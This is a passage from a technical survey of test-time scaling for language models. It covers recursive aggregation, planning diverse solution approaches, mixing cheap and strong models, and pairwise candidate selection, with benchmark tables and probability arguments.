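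ParaGator simultaneously trains the same model to aggregate, with the usual reward for a correct final answer. The most informative baseline also trains both tasks together but rewards the first answers separately. Both started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward for the first answers | First-round pass@1 | First-round pass@4 | Pass@1 after three rounds |
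|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer separately | 24.9 | 33.2 | 27.5 |
| Pass@k (ParaGator) | 26.2 | 37.2 | 34.0 |

(The paper prints 33.2 as ParaGator's average pass@4, but its four benchmark scores average 37.2.)

ParaGator's final score is also 2.5 points higher than that of the previous section's model trained only to aggregate stored answers. But a more varied first pool can't fully explain ParaGator's gains, because on OlympiadBench its first-round pass@4 was slightly lower than the baseline's (54.5% against 55.2%), yet its final score was almost 8 points higher. The change of reward must have improved the aggregator too, perhaps because it trained on more useful groups of answers.

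The advantage was less consistent with a stronger starting model. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on scientific and mathematical problems, ParaGator beat the same baseline by 2.4 points on competition mathematics but scored 0.6 points lower on PrincipiaBench, whose answers are expressions such as equations and matrices. Most of the competition gain came from AIME.

### Planning different approaches before solving

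A model can also decide how its attempts should differ before it makes them. Independent attempts often repeat the same mistake, so coordination could help even if no single attempt improves. If each of four attempts succeeds with probability 0.2, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59, when they are independent, and 0.8 when they are coordinated so that no two succeed together. More generally, for k attempts that each succeed with probability p, coordination can raise pass@k from 1 − (1 − p)^k to at most min(1, kp).

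Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, split the work between a planner and an executor. The planner writes four short solution outlines in one pass, so it can make each one different from those before it. The executor then writes a full solution from each outline without seeing the others. To get 64 candidates, they repeat this 16 times. For a game about removing tokens from a stack, the four outlines used pattern-finding, dynamic programming, graph theory and modular arithmetic.

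They used Qwen3 reasoning models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as executors, but base models as planners, because the reasoning models tended to choose one approach and start solving. They also trained planners by reinforcement learning, with pass@4 as the reward and the executor fixed. During training, they limited each solution to 4,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 in the tests. With 10,000 tokens, the executor could abandon a bad outline and still find the answer, so bad plans were rewarded. Training with the full 10,000 tokens lowered pass@64 by 7.8 points.

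The table compares planning with ordinary repeated sampling on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, with planner and executor of the same size.

| Executor | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Repeated sampling | 25.4 | 38.9 | 53.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Untrained planner | 25.2 | 39.5 | 57.8 |
| 1.7 billion | Trained planner | 27.5 | 41.1 | 62.2 |
| 4 billion | Repeated sampling | 37.2 | 49.4 | 65.6 |
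| 4 billion | Untrained planner | 31.6 | 49.8 | 66.7 |
| 4 billion | Trained planner | 39.8 | 53.1 | 70.0 |

Across the five mathematics benchmarks, the trained planners raised pass@64 by an average of 6.4 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger one. With 32 candidates, they beat repeated sampling with 64. They also beat Guided Sampling, an earlier method that lists relevant concepts one after another and then uses them to guide the solutions.

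Planning can lower pass@1, most clearly in the 4-billion-parameter model with an untrained planner. Its pass@1 fell by 5.6 points while its pass@64 rose by only 1.1, presumably because some outlines led the model in a worse direction than it would have chosen itself. Training eliminated this drop. Planning also helps little in small pools. For a pool of 16, the usual size in RSA, the gain probably lies between those at 4 and 64.

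Wu and colleagues had another model sort the solutions by approach and found that both planners produced more approaches than repeated sampling. The untrained planner produced the most overall, but the trained one had the most variety among correct solutions. That fits the trained planner's higher scores and suggests that an approach helps only if the model can carry it out. Executors followed the outlines they were given about 70% of the time.

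The experiments measured pass@k and didn't test repeated aggregation on the planned candidates. Four different approaches might help an aggregator, or they might be harder to compare.

### Training on different approaches

Gurung and colleagues tested variety with RSA. They had a model list several approaches to each problem, wrote solutions that followed them, and trained the same model on the results. After training, the model gets only the original question, with no separate planning step.

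They compared two ways of getting a model to propose approaches. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists approaches with an estimated probability for each. In GROOT, their own method, the model draws a decision tree of possible strategies and picks different paths from root to leaf. A separate call then turns each approach into a full solution. The model is told to present the reasoning as its own, and the researchers discard solutions that mention this instruction.

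Gurung and colleagues took their training problems from Cobalt, a set of competitive programming tasks, and kept only the hard ones, which the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four attempts per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the 1,833 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 42. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GROOT's correct solutions and compared it with the original model and with models fine-tuned on correct solutions from ordinary sampling, using either 4 attempts per problem or 64 at a high temperature.

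The RSA runs used 16 candidates, groups of four and ten iterations, with the same trained model throughout. The table covers LiveCodeBench and OJBench, two benchmarks that weren't part of the training. Pass@8 comes from a separate test of independent samples at a slightly lower temperature.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench pass@8 | LiveCodeBench, RSA start → end | OJBench pass@8 | OJBench, RSA start → end |
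|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 34.2 → 39.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 → 12.6 |
| Ordinary, 4 attempts | 43.4 | 34.6 → 40.4 | 14.6 | 9.1 → 12.5 |
| Ordinary, 64 attempts | 44.8 | 34.7 → 42.5 | 15.4 | 9.2 → 13.4 |
| GROOT, 4 attempts | 47.3 | 33.9 → 44.5 | 18.1 | 9.3 → 14.1 |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 attempts | 48.2 | 33.4 → 45.1 | 18.2 | 9.3 → 14.1 |

All the models started with nearly the same average accuracy, but those trained on varied approaches had a higher pass@8 and finished higher. On LiveCodeBench, Verbalized Sampling ended 5.2 points above the untrained model despite starting 0.8 points below it. The temperature experiment showed the same pattern, with much smaller differences. On OJBench, only about half of the improvement in pass@8 carried over to the final result.

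Correctness alone doesn't explain the benefit. Gurung and colleagues trained models only on wrong solutions from the two planning methods, and these models reached an average pass@64 of 12.8% and 14.8% on hard problems from the same two benchmarks. Training on correct solutions from the small model's own ordinary sampling reached 9.2% at best. Using only correct solutions from the planning methods raised the averages to 15.5% and 17.5%. Ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher also helped less than the small model's own varied solutions.

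Longer answers may explain some of the gain. On Cobalt training problems, the models trained on varied approaches hit the 8,000-token limit in 28–33% of their answers, compared with about 3% for the untrained model. They therefore reason for longer as well as in more varied ways, and in the RSA comparison they use more computation for the same number of candidates. The trained model also both generates the first pool and recombines it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better first pool from that of better recombination.

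### Variety is still at risk in later rounds

The results only partly carried over to a second model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano with 4 billion parameters. Training on varied approaches again raised pass@k, but most of the advantage disappeared during RSA. On OJBench, the model trained with Verbalized Sampling had a pass@8 of 14.5%, against 8.8% for one trained on ordinary samples with eight attempts per problem. After ten iterations of RSA, the Verbalized Sampling model scored 8.4% and the ordinary one 9.3%, a difference of only about two problems. Gurung and colleagues suggest that Nemotron is weaker at combining answers.

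Later rounds can easily lose this kind of early gain. When pass@N rises and pass@1 doesn't, the newly covered questions tend to have only one or two correct candidates each, and recombination is most likely to drop answers that are this rare. In the earlier probability model with g(1) = 0.5, the risk of eventually losing the correct answer falls from just under 20% to about 4% when there is a second independent correct candidate. A stronger first pool often supplies that second candidate, while a more varied one may use its place for a different approach.

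Temperature and planning are also applied only once if the later rounds use the standard procedure, so an approach that the aggregator ignores in the first round is lost unless the model generates it again. Fine-tuning affects every round, because the same model writes all the candidates, but the Nemotron runs show that it doesn't necessarily make the model better at recognising a correct minority answer.

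## Mixing different models

When a single model writes every candidate, its typical mistakes can return in any round, even if it was trained on varied approaches. Researchers have therefore tried using several models in one run. If the models make different errors, they are less likely to converge on the same wrong answer, because one model may reject an answer that another keeps repeating.

A second model can also help just by being better at some questions. Suppose model A solves a question 2% of the time and model B solves it 10% of the time. Sixteen independent candidates from A include a correct one with probability 28%, while eight from each model raise this to 63%. If the rates are swapped, replacing half of A's candidates with B's lowers the probability from 81% to 63%. With these numbers, the mixed pool does better on average unless A is better on more than about two thirds of the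 questions.

Adding a second model can also help a run escape a wrong attractor, even if that model can't solve the problem itself. If a method carries one answer forward and picks a model at random at each step, its chance per step of leaving a set of answers is the average of the models' chances. Suppose two models leave a wrong attractor with probability 5% per step and a third leaves with probability 50%. After ten steps, a run with only the first model has a 60% chance of never having left, compared with 11% for a run that switches among all three. The same averaging applies to correct answers, so adding a model that often abandons them makes the run more likely to lose a correct answer.

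### Routing groups between a cheap and a strong model

Maheswaran and colleagues designed Squeeze Evolve to reduce the cost of RSA as well as to preserve diversity. It uses an expensive strong model and a cheaper, usually weaker one:

1. The strong model writes the whole first pool, a choice based on the role-swap test in the previous section.
2. In each round, the method draws random groups, as RSA does, and gives each group a score for confidence or for the number of different answers.
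3. Groups that look easy (high confidence or few different answers) go to the cheap model, and the others go to the strong one. Groups that already agree can skip both models and get a majority vote or a random pick instead.
4. The new candidates from all these routes form the next pool.

The confidence score uses the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). At position i in a candidate, it takes the k most likely tokens, v₁ to v_k, and computes

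$$c(i) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(v_j)$$

A higher score means more confidence, because when the model strongly prefers one token, the other k − 1 have tiny probabilities, and their logarithms dominate the average. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.7. The method averages this score over the tokens in a candidate, then over the candidates in a group.

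A model already computes these probabilities as it writes, so scoring its own candidates adds almost no computation. Scoring another model's candidates takes one extra pass over the text. If a provider hides the probabilities, the method counts different final answers instead.

For the mathematics and coding runs, the user chooses a percentile p, and the strong model gets the groups whose confidence falls in the lowest p percent for that question. With 16 groups and p = 10, it usually gets two groups per round. With p = 0, the strong model writes the first pool but does no recombining.

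Groups with at least one correct candidate had consistently higher confidence than groups with none, so confidence does help predict correctness. But it also means the least confident groups often contain no correct candidates. In the same researchers' tests of aggregation, the larger model had hardly any advantage on such groups and was most useful when a group contained both right and wrong candidates. The routing rule may therefore send the larger model some of the groups where it helps least.

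The table shows typical results with pools of 16, groups of four and ten steps, averaged over four runs. Accuracy is in percent, and the cost is per problem.

| Benchmark | Cheap and strong model | p | Cheap alone | Strong alone | Mixed | Cost, strong alone → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-30B Instruct and Thinking | 0 | 77.8 | 89.2 | 90.7 | $0.94 → $0.66 |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | 10 | 80.8 | 89.7 | 92.0 | $0.41 → $0.25 |
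| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-30B Instruct and GPT-5 mini | 20 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 83.6 | $0.52 → $0.35 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | 10 | 68.9 | 75.9 | 75.6 | $0.44 → $0.22 |

The savings are clear, but the gains in accuracy are small. Each benchmark has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. On average, the mixed runs gained less than half a question on AIME and about two thirds of a question on HMMT. Averaging over four runs reduces the sampling noise, but all four runs use the same 30 questions for each benchmark.

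The AIME result also provides little evidence about mixing models in later rounds, because with p = 0 the Instruct model did all the recombining after the first pool. HMMT provides better evidence. The mixed run scored 92.0% there when the strong model handled two groups per round and 87.9% when it handled none, so a little help from the strong model seems to have added about 4 points.

Maheswaran and colleagues tested six mixed settings on LiveCodeBench, where pass@N falls most clearly under RSA. All six were less accurate than the strong model alone, by 0.3 to 5.1 points.

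### Flatter curves without higher accuracy

The main evidence that Squeeze Evolve preserves diversity is the GPQA-Diamond comparison described earlier, where the curves for diversity and pass@K stayed higher and flatter in mixed-model runs than in single-model runs. Maheswaran and colleagues argue that models with different reasoning styles preserve different lines of reasoning in the pool.

Mixing mostly didn't improve final accuracy on the same benchmark. Mixing the two Qwen3-30B models raised it from 74.0% to 75.9%, but mixed runs with GPT-OSS models or with the larger Qwen3-235B scored slightly below the strong model alone. With GPT-5 mini as the strong model, all eight mixed settings scored 1.4 to 6.2 points lower than GPT-5 mini alone. A higher pass@K seems to have helped little without a selector that could find the extra correct answers. Some of those answers may also be lucky guesses,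 which a good selector would have no basis for choosing.

A cheaper model may be able to handle the later rounds, even without access to the images a question is about. On MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 questions about pictures and diagrams, the strong model (Kimi K2.5 Thinking) wrote the first pool of answers. A cheaper Qwen model then did all the recombining, with only the descriptions in those answers to tell it about the images. This arrangement scored 79.1%, compared with 78.6% when Kimi did everything, at less than half the cost. On BabyVision, which tests basic visual skills, it scored 2 points lower than using Kimi throughout.

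### ARC-AGI-2: fewer rewrites or more models?

Squeeze Evolve's largest gain came on ARC-AGI-2, but that gain didn't require a second model. Maheswaran and colleagues used pools of four answers and groups of two on the benchmark's 120 public tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated every initial pool. Only groups whose answers differed went to a model, and the rest went to a majority vote.

| Method | Models that recombine | Recombination | Accuracy | Cost per task |
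|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | None | None | 88.1% | $0.98 |
| RSA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full run | 93.3% | $28.85 |
| Squeeze Evolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full run | 97.5% | $7.74 |
| Squeeze Evolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Once | 94.2% | $5.62 |
| Squeeze Evolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Once | 97.5% | $5.93 |

When the method stopped recombining groups of answers that agreed, accuracy with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone rose from 93.3% to 97.5%, or five more tasks, and the cost fell to about a quarter. One likely reason for the higher accuracy is that each rewrite of a correct grid risks getting a square wrong, and a single wrong square makes the whole answer fail.

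Adding the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash to this rule lowered the cost from $7.74 to $5.93 without changing the error rate. In the version with Flash, cases with at least three different answers go to Pro and other disagreements go to Flash. (The count presumably covers the whole pool of four, since a group of two can't contain three answers.)

Most or all of that saving seems to come from stopping after one recombination. A single recombination with Pro alone cost slightly less, at $5.62, but solved four fewer tasks than the version with Flash. Flash may therefore have helped the run reach its final accuracy sooner, although four tasks in 120 is a small difference. Maheswaran and colleagues report that the mixed run reached the pool's pass@k after this one step. If so, choosing better among the existing answers could not have raised the score further.

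Under the voting rule, once every candidate in a pool gives the same answer, every group goes to a vote and no model works on the question again, so the pool cannot regain diversity. This is efficient if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the mistake can no longer be corrected.

### Switching models at random

Squeeze Evolve chooses models partly by cost, so it doesn't cleanly test whether different models escape each other's attractors. Rance and colleagues tested this more directly. Before each call, they picked one of three models with equal probability: Gemma 3 12B, Granite 4.1 8B or GPT-OSS-120B, which was by far the strongest. They kept the methods, benchmarks and number of answers from their earlier experiments on attractors.

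The table compares this mixture with GPT-OSS-120B alone. All figures are percentages, averaged over the two olympiad benchmarks and the puzzle games.

| Method | Caught by the fourth state: one model | Mixture | Coverage: one model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cache | 37.6 | 18.0 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| Self-refinement | 40.6 | 21.1 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| RSA | 80.8 | 56.2 | 75.2 | 79.5 |

On average, the share of runs caught in an attractor by the fourth state was 21.2 percentage points lower with mixed models. Some of this reduction may come from style, since different models may describe the same approach differently, which would put their answers in different clusters. The change in coverage is more convincing because coverage depends only on whether a correct answer appeared.

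Mixed runs covered 3.3 percentage points more of the questions than the same number of independent samples from the same three models. Independent samples from GPT-OSS-120B alone are a stronger baseline, covering 75.4% of questions compared with 74.0% for independent samples from all three models. Mixed runs beat the GPT-OSS-120B baseline by about 1.9 points on average. Most of this gain comes from RSA, which gained about 4 points, while the other two methods gained less than 1 point each.

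This comparison also helps to separate variety from ability. Independent samples from the mixture covered fewer questions than samples from GPT-OSS-120B alone on all three benchmarks, which suggests that Gemma and Granite didn't often solve questions that GPT-OSS-120B couldn't. The mixture was useful only when the models read earlier answers, which supports the idea that the weaker models help by leading the run to different answers. The mixed runs made only a third as many calls to the strongest model, so this is a rather strict test of the mixture.

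On one olympiad problem, a wrong answer from a second model helped GPT-OSS-120B find the correct one. The task was to find the 132nd integer with a certain property, and no single model had solved it with either independent or sequential attempts. Runs with GPT-OSS-120B alone kept returning 17,424, the 132nd square number, from a derivation that was mostly right but wrongly included some even numbers. Gemma often answered 132, which is further off but came from a different approach. When GPT-OSS-120B had to reconcile the two answers, it identified the inconsistency and answered 263, the 132nd odd number. In the next round it reached the correct answer, 69,169, which is 263 squared. Rance and colleagues picked this example by hand.

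Adding noise in other ways didn't work as well. The researchers rewrote the question in 100 ways and used a random version for each call, but coverage didn't clearly improve, and for RSA on IMO-AnswerBench it fell from 80.0% to 78.4%. Raising the temperature made no meaningful difference either. A model given a new wording or a higher temperature probably still makes many of the same mistakes.

The choice of models mattered too, although these tests used only one run per question. Gains were smallest when the models came from the same family (GPT-OSS-20B and 120B) or had similar abilities (Gemma and Granite). Larger models can also benefit from mixing. On AMO-Bench-P, a mixture that used Qwen3-235B for three quarters of calls and GPT-OSS-120B for the rest kept solving new questions after the single-model run had levelled off.

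Mixing lowered coverage by 5 to 9 points for all three methods on the older grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-OSS-120B rarely got stuck on these puzzles, so mixing had little to fix, and replacing two thirds of the model's calls with weaker models reduced coverage substantially. Rance and colleagues suggest that a puzzle with no stated rules gives a model less material for arguing that a wrong answer must be right.

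### Finding correct answers and keeping them

To study the trade-off between escaping wrong answers and keeping correct ones, Rance and colleagues varied how often RSA used the strongest of the three models. A setting c, from 0 to 1, gives the models these probabilities:

$$\frac{1+2c}{3}, \qquad \frac{1-c}{3}, \qquad \frac{1-c}{3}$$

At c = 0 all three models are equally likely to be chosen, and at c = 1 the run uses only the strongest model. Coverage was highest at c = 0.75, where the strongest model writes about 83% of the candidates. Final accuracy was highest at c = 1, because the strongest model alone was best at keeping a correct answer once the pool contained one.

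A toy calculation shows why coverage can peak at such a high share. Suppose that solving a hard question takes one call to a weaker model, to leave the attractor, followed by k calls to the strong model, to work out the new idea. If the strong model's share is s, a given sequence of k + 1 calls has this pattern with probability

$$(1-s)\,s^k$$

This is zero if the run uses only the strong model, and it is highest at s = k/(k + 1). For k = 5, the best share is 5/6, or 83%. Real RSA runs are less orderly, but the calculation suggests an occasional interruption can be enough if developing an idea takes much longer than finding it.

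Exploration helps most early and stability helps most late, so Rance and colleagues shifted gradually from one to the other. They started RSA at c = 0.75 and raised c in equal steps until it reached 1 for the last candidate. Over ten generations of 12 candidates each, the weaker models would write only about ten of the 120. Compared with using GPT-OSS-120B throughout, final accuracy was 2.2 points higher on IMO-AnswerBench and 2.3 points higher on the puzzle games, and the cost was about 3.5% lower.

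These gains are about nine questions out of 400 and two out of 100, so the first is more reliable. They also depend on an exploration setting that the researchers had already found to work well with the same models. Still, this is the best evidence so far that mixing models can improve a repeated method's final answer and not just its coverage.

### The case for one strong model

With a single aggregation step, mixing models often does worse than sampling the best model several times. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on AlpacaEval 2.0, using the same model to combine the answers in both cases. Combining one answer from each of the six models in the original Mixture-of-Agents experiments scored 59.1%, while combining six answers from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 65.7%.

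The mixture started with much weaker answers. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, but the six models averaged about 37%, and the weakest scored 25.4%. The result differs from an earlier single-model test by Wang and colleagues, who introduced Mixture-of-Agents. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier test used a weaker model to write the answers.

They then tried three smaller models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. The table compares 13 mixtures of six answers with six answers from the best model for each task. The general-knowledge model combined the answers in every case except the single attempts.

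| Test | Best model, one attempt | Best of the 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than one attempt by the specialist. Mixing came closest on general knowledge, where the gap between the three models was smallest. However, the single-model approach requires knowing which model is best for each task. Li and colleagues also built a combined test that favoured mixing because each model was best on a different part. Only two mixtures beat the single-model approach on that test, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

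In more than 200 further experiments, higher average answer quality and greater diversity, measured with the Vendi score, were both associated with better results, but quality mattered more. The best results usually came from sets of answers with high quality and fairly low diversity.

This conflicts less with the results on attractors than it might seem to, because Li and colleagues measured the output of one aggregation, not a long run in which the models could get stuck. Their result matches the end of the gradual shift, where using only the strongest model gave the best final accuracy. It also fits Wen and colleagues' finding that wrong proposals from weaker models made a strong reviewer less accurate.

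### What models lose by reading each other's answers

A team of different models starts with more variety than a team of identical ones, but may lose it as soon as its members share their work. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested this on 11 optimization tasks, such as finding short routes between cities and designing drug-like molecules. A program scored every solution. Each team either combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models, or used several copies of one of them.

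The researchers measured how much each way of working together improved on the best solution the same models found working independently. A trivial solution scores 0 and the best known result scores 1.

| Way of working together | Copies of one model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model revises the last one's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
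| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Independent solutions, then one synthesis | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Reading complete solutions helped teams of identical models but hurt mixed teams, a loss that Ann and colleagues call the interaction tax. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, the best of three independent solutions, which is harder to beat when the models have different strengths. A score below the baseline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that interaction destroyed good ideas.

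Ann and colleagues conclude that when models read one another's solutions in full, the solutions converge within one round. They report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after. According to their detailed results, both figures come from Mixture-of-Agents, with and without the final synthesis. The average for debate was 0.312, almost the same as without interaction, so the reported drop doesn't show convergence in debate.

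The scores from individual rounds are better evidence. In mixed debates, the models exchanged only criticism before the second round and read complete solutions before the third. On a task about sets of numbers and their differences, where lower is better, their average score fell from 889 to 72, then rose to 274. Teams with only one model improved steadily, from 436 to 132 to 66. On a second task, mixed debates also improved in the second round and got worse in the third. The timing fits the explanation, though two tasks can't establish a general rule.

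The synthesis step usually selected one proposal and rarely combined ideas. On five of the seven tasks examined, it copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time, which was easy because the prompt included each proposal's score.

Most of the benefit of mixing models came from one task. In a controlled comparison on three tasks, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than teams with only one model. When a problem named after Paul Erdős is excluded, the gain falls to 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. On that problem, GPT-4o gave the same trivial constant function every time, and it happened to score 0.710, far better than most solutions from the other models. The mixed team did well because it included GPT-4o, and a team of three GPT-4o copies would have had the same answer.

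Low correlation between the models' errors was a poor predictor of where mixing would help. Of the three tasks in the controlled comparison, the models' scores were least correlated on drug design, where a good run by one model tended to go with a bad run by another. Yet mixing gained only 0.026 there, against 0.126 on the task about differences and 0.482 on the Erdős problem. Mixing models that fail at different times improves the best solution only if at least one of them sometimes does much better than the others.

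Criticism helped mixed teams on one task and hurt them on another. In a packing problem with a weight limit, debate between different models produced a valid solution in all ten runs, compared with two out of ten for debate between copies of one model. In a problem that forbids any three evenly spaced numbers, mixed debate never produced a valid solution, while single-model debate did in six out of ten runs. Ann and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy the error is to find, since checking a total weight is simpler than searching many triples. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate test with Gemini alone, criticism raised the share of valid solutions to 73% on the number problem and only 47% on the packing problem.

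### Group size and independence in idea generation

Similar losses appear in tasks with no single correct answer. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of models discuss and write research proposals on 20 topics, with 1,000 proposals for each setting. Most experiments used copies of one model, DeepSeek-V3, in different roles such as senior expert or junior researcher.

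Larger groups added little variety. As groups grew from three members to seven, the Vendi score per member fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3 effective kinds of proposal.

The pattern of communication mattered more. Groups converged sooner when members could read and respond to everyone else. Diversity at the start was highest when each member wrote privately before the discussion. Splitting the group into subgroups preserved more disagreement later. RSA's small random groups may help for a similar reason.

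Roles also had a large effect. Groups of junior researchers with no leader reached a Vendi score of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. The expert groups' proposals were rated slightly higher for quality (8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88), but DeepSeek-V3 also gave those ratings, so they may partly reflect its own biases. Chen and colleagues report that the ranking of these group structures stayed the same when they mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

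When five expert annotators compared diversity, the Vendi score agreed with their judgements 87% of the time. This makes it more trustworthy here than embedding measures are for mathematical strategies. But research proposals have no answer key, so the study can't show whether the ideas that disappeared were good.

### When mixing helps

The best use of a second model depends on how the system chooses its final answer. If a test suite will check every candidate, coverage matters most, and a mixture can be worthwhile even if it often drops correct answers in later rounds, as long as the system saves them when they appear. If the system chooses by random pick or vote, the strongest model should probably do most of the work, including all of the final rounds.

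A second model can help much more when runs with the strong model settle early on different wrong answers than when the strong model keeps making progress, as it did on ARC-AGI-1. Running the strong model two or three times on a sample of questions takes fairly little compute and can show which is happening. If the runs disagree about the final answer but each hardly changes after the first few rounds, mixing is worth trying.

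Independent first attempts seem safer than having models read each other's work from the start, because the run then at least begins with a varied pool. It is less clear how different the models should be. A much weaker model lowers the quality of the pool, but Rance and colleagues saw some of their smallest gains with models of similar ability. Both models in that test were weak, and neither Rance and colleagues nor Ann and colleagues mixed several current frontier models. Frontier models could differ in their habits without differing much in quality, which would avoid much of the harm seen in these experiments, unless similar training has also given them similar mistakes.

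## Selection by the model's own judgement

Mixed pools often contained correct answers that the run failed to use, because a vote or a random pick seldom selects an answer that appears in only one candidate. Scoring the candidates could help, either to choose the final answer or to choose which candidates the model reads in the next round. Without a test suite or an answer key, the scores have to come from a language model, usually the one that wrote the candidates.

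### What selection does to a minority answer

Standard RSA draws its groups uniformly from the pool. Suppose instead that a judge scores all N candidates after each round, and the run draws its groups only from the better half. A candidate that makes the cut then appears in 2K groups on average instead of K. If the judge keeps a lone correct candidate with probability s, its average number of correct successors is

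$$2K \cdot s \cdot g(1)$$

where g(1) is again the chance that the aggregator writes a correct answer from a group with one correct member. Without the filter, the average was K·g(1), so the filter raises it whenever s is above one half.

But the filter also adds another way to lose the answer, because a candidate in the discarded half has no successors. For N = 16 and K = 4, the two effects combine as follows.

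| Chance that the judge keeps the correct candidate | Successors, g(1) = 0.25 | Loss in one round | Successors, g(1) = 0.5 | Loss in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.0 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.21 | 3.6 | 0.11 |

A judge that chooses at random leaves the average unchanged but makes losing the correct answer in the first round much more likely. A good judge helps most when the aggregator is weak. With g(1) = 0.5, even a judge that keeps the correct candidate nine times out of ten barely lowers the first-round risk. But when the correct answer survives, it leaves more copies, so the total risk over all later rounds falls from just under 20% to about 12% if the judge's mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because a judge that wrongly rejects an argument once is likely to reject copies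 of it too.

The filter also halves the number of parents. Under random copying, a pool of N loses on average a fraction 1/N of its diversity per round, a rate that *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also derives for repeated replacement by finite samples. When 16 new candidates come from eight parents, the fraction is 1/8. After nine rounds, the chance that two candidates differ averages 30% of its starting value, compared with 56% without the filter. Random scores would therefore speed up the narrowing without making the answers more accurate. Informative scores narrow the pool towards correct answers, while scores with a consistent error can narrow it towards wrong ones.

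### V1: rating candidates in pairs

The simplest method is to have the model rate each candidate separately from 1 to 10, but these ratings tend to cluster at the top of the scale. On one programming problem tested by Singh and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave full marks to 12 of its 16 candidates, although only four were correct. It selected a brute-force program that was too slow for large inputs.

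Their method, V1, shows the model two candidates side by side and asks for a rating of each. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one. If the ratings are rᵢ and rⱼ, the comparison has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

and a candidate's score is its weighted win rate over all its opponents:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If a candidate wins one comparison 9–3 and loses another 6–7, the comparisons have weights of 0.67 and 0.11, so the candidate's score is 0.86, compared with a plain win rate of 0.5.

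Comparing every pair would take a lot of compute, since 16 candidates form 120 pairs. V1 instead makes a fixed number of comparisons, usually one to three per candidate. It first tries to compare every candidate with at least two others. It then sorts the candidates by score and pairs those with similar scores, preferably ones it hasn't already compared, much as a Swiss-system chess tournament does. These comparisons are the most informative, because the result is largely predictable when the scores are far apart.

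The table shows how many percentage points V1 gained over rating candidates one at a time, with 16 candidates per question.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (165 problems) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5 (279) | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (30) | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The largest gain, 10 points, is only three problems. The programming results are more reliable, because the 8.6-point gain on LiveCodeBench-v5 is 24 problems. V1 also helped with real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 issues and judged them using only the issue description and the code changes. The first patch solved 26.3% of the issues, the patch rated highest when each was rated on its own solved 28.3%, and the patch chosen by V1 solved 33.3%.

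V1 can find the correct answer even when only one candidate has it right. On a problem about binary strings, one of 16 programs was correct. Rated alone, it got 8 out of 10, while a wrong program got 10. In pairwise comparisons, the correct program won every match.

Side-by-side comparison can also select the wrong answer. For one issue in Django, a Python web framework, the correct patch was a small change in one place. V1 chose a patch that changed two files and broke something else, while rating each patch separately led to the correct choice. Singh and colleagues suggest that the longer patch looked more thorough next to the short one.

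### Keeping the first pool intact

Unlike RSA, a selector leaves the pool unchanged no matter how many comparisons it makes, so Pass@N can't fall. A better judge or a test suite could still find a correct candidate that the first judge missed.

On LiveCodeBench-v6, V1 reached 76% accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B, using 16 candidates and 48 comparisons. This was higher than RSA's best accuracy in the same tests and took 64 model calls, while a full RSA run with 16 candidates and ten steps takes about 160. However, programming favours selection because RSA loses more of its pass@N there than in mathematics.

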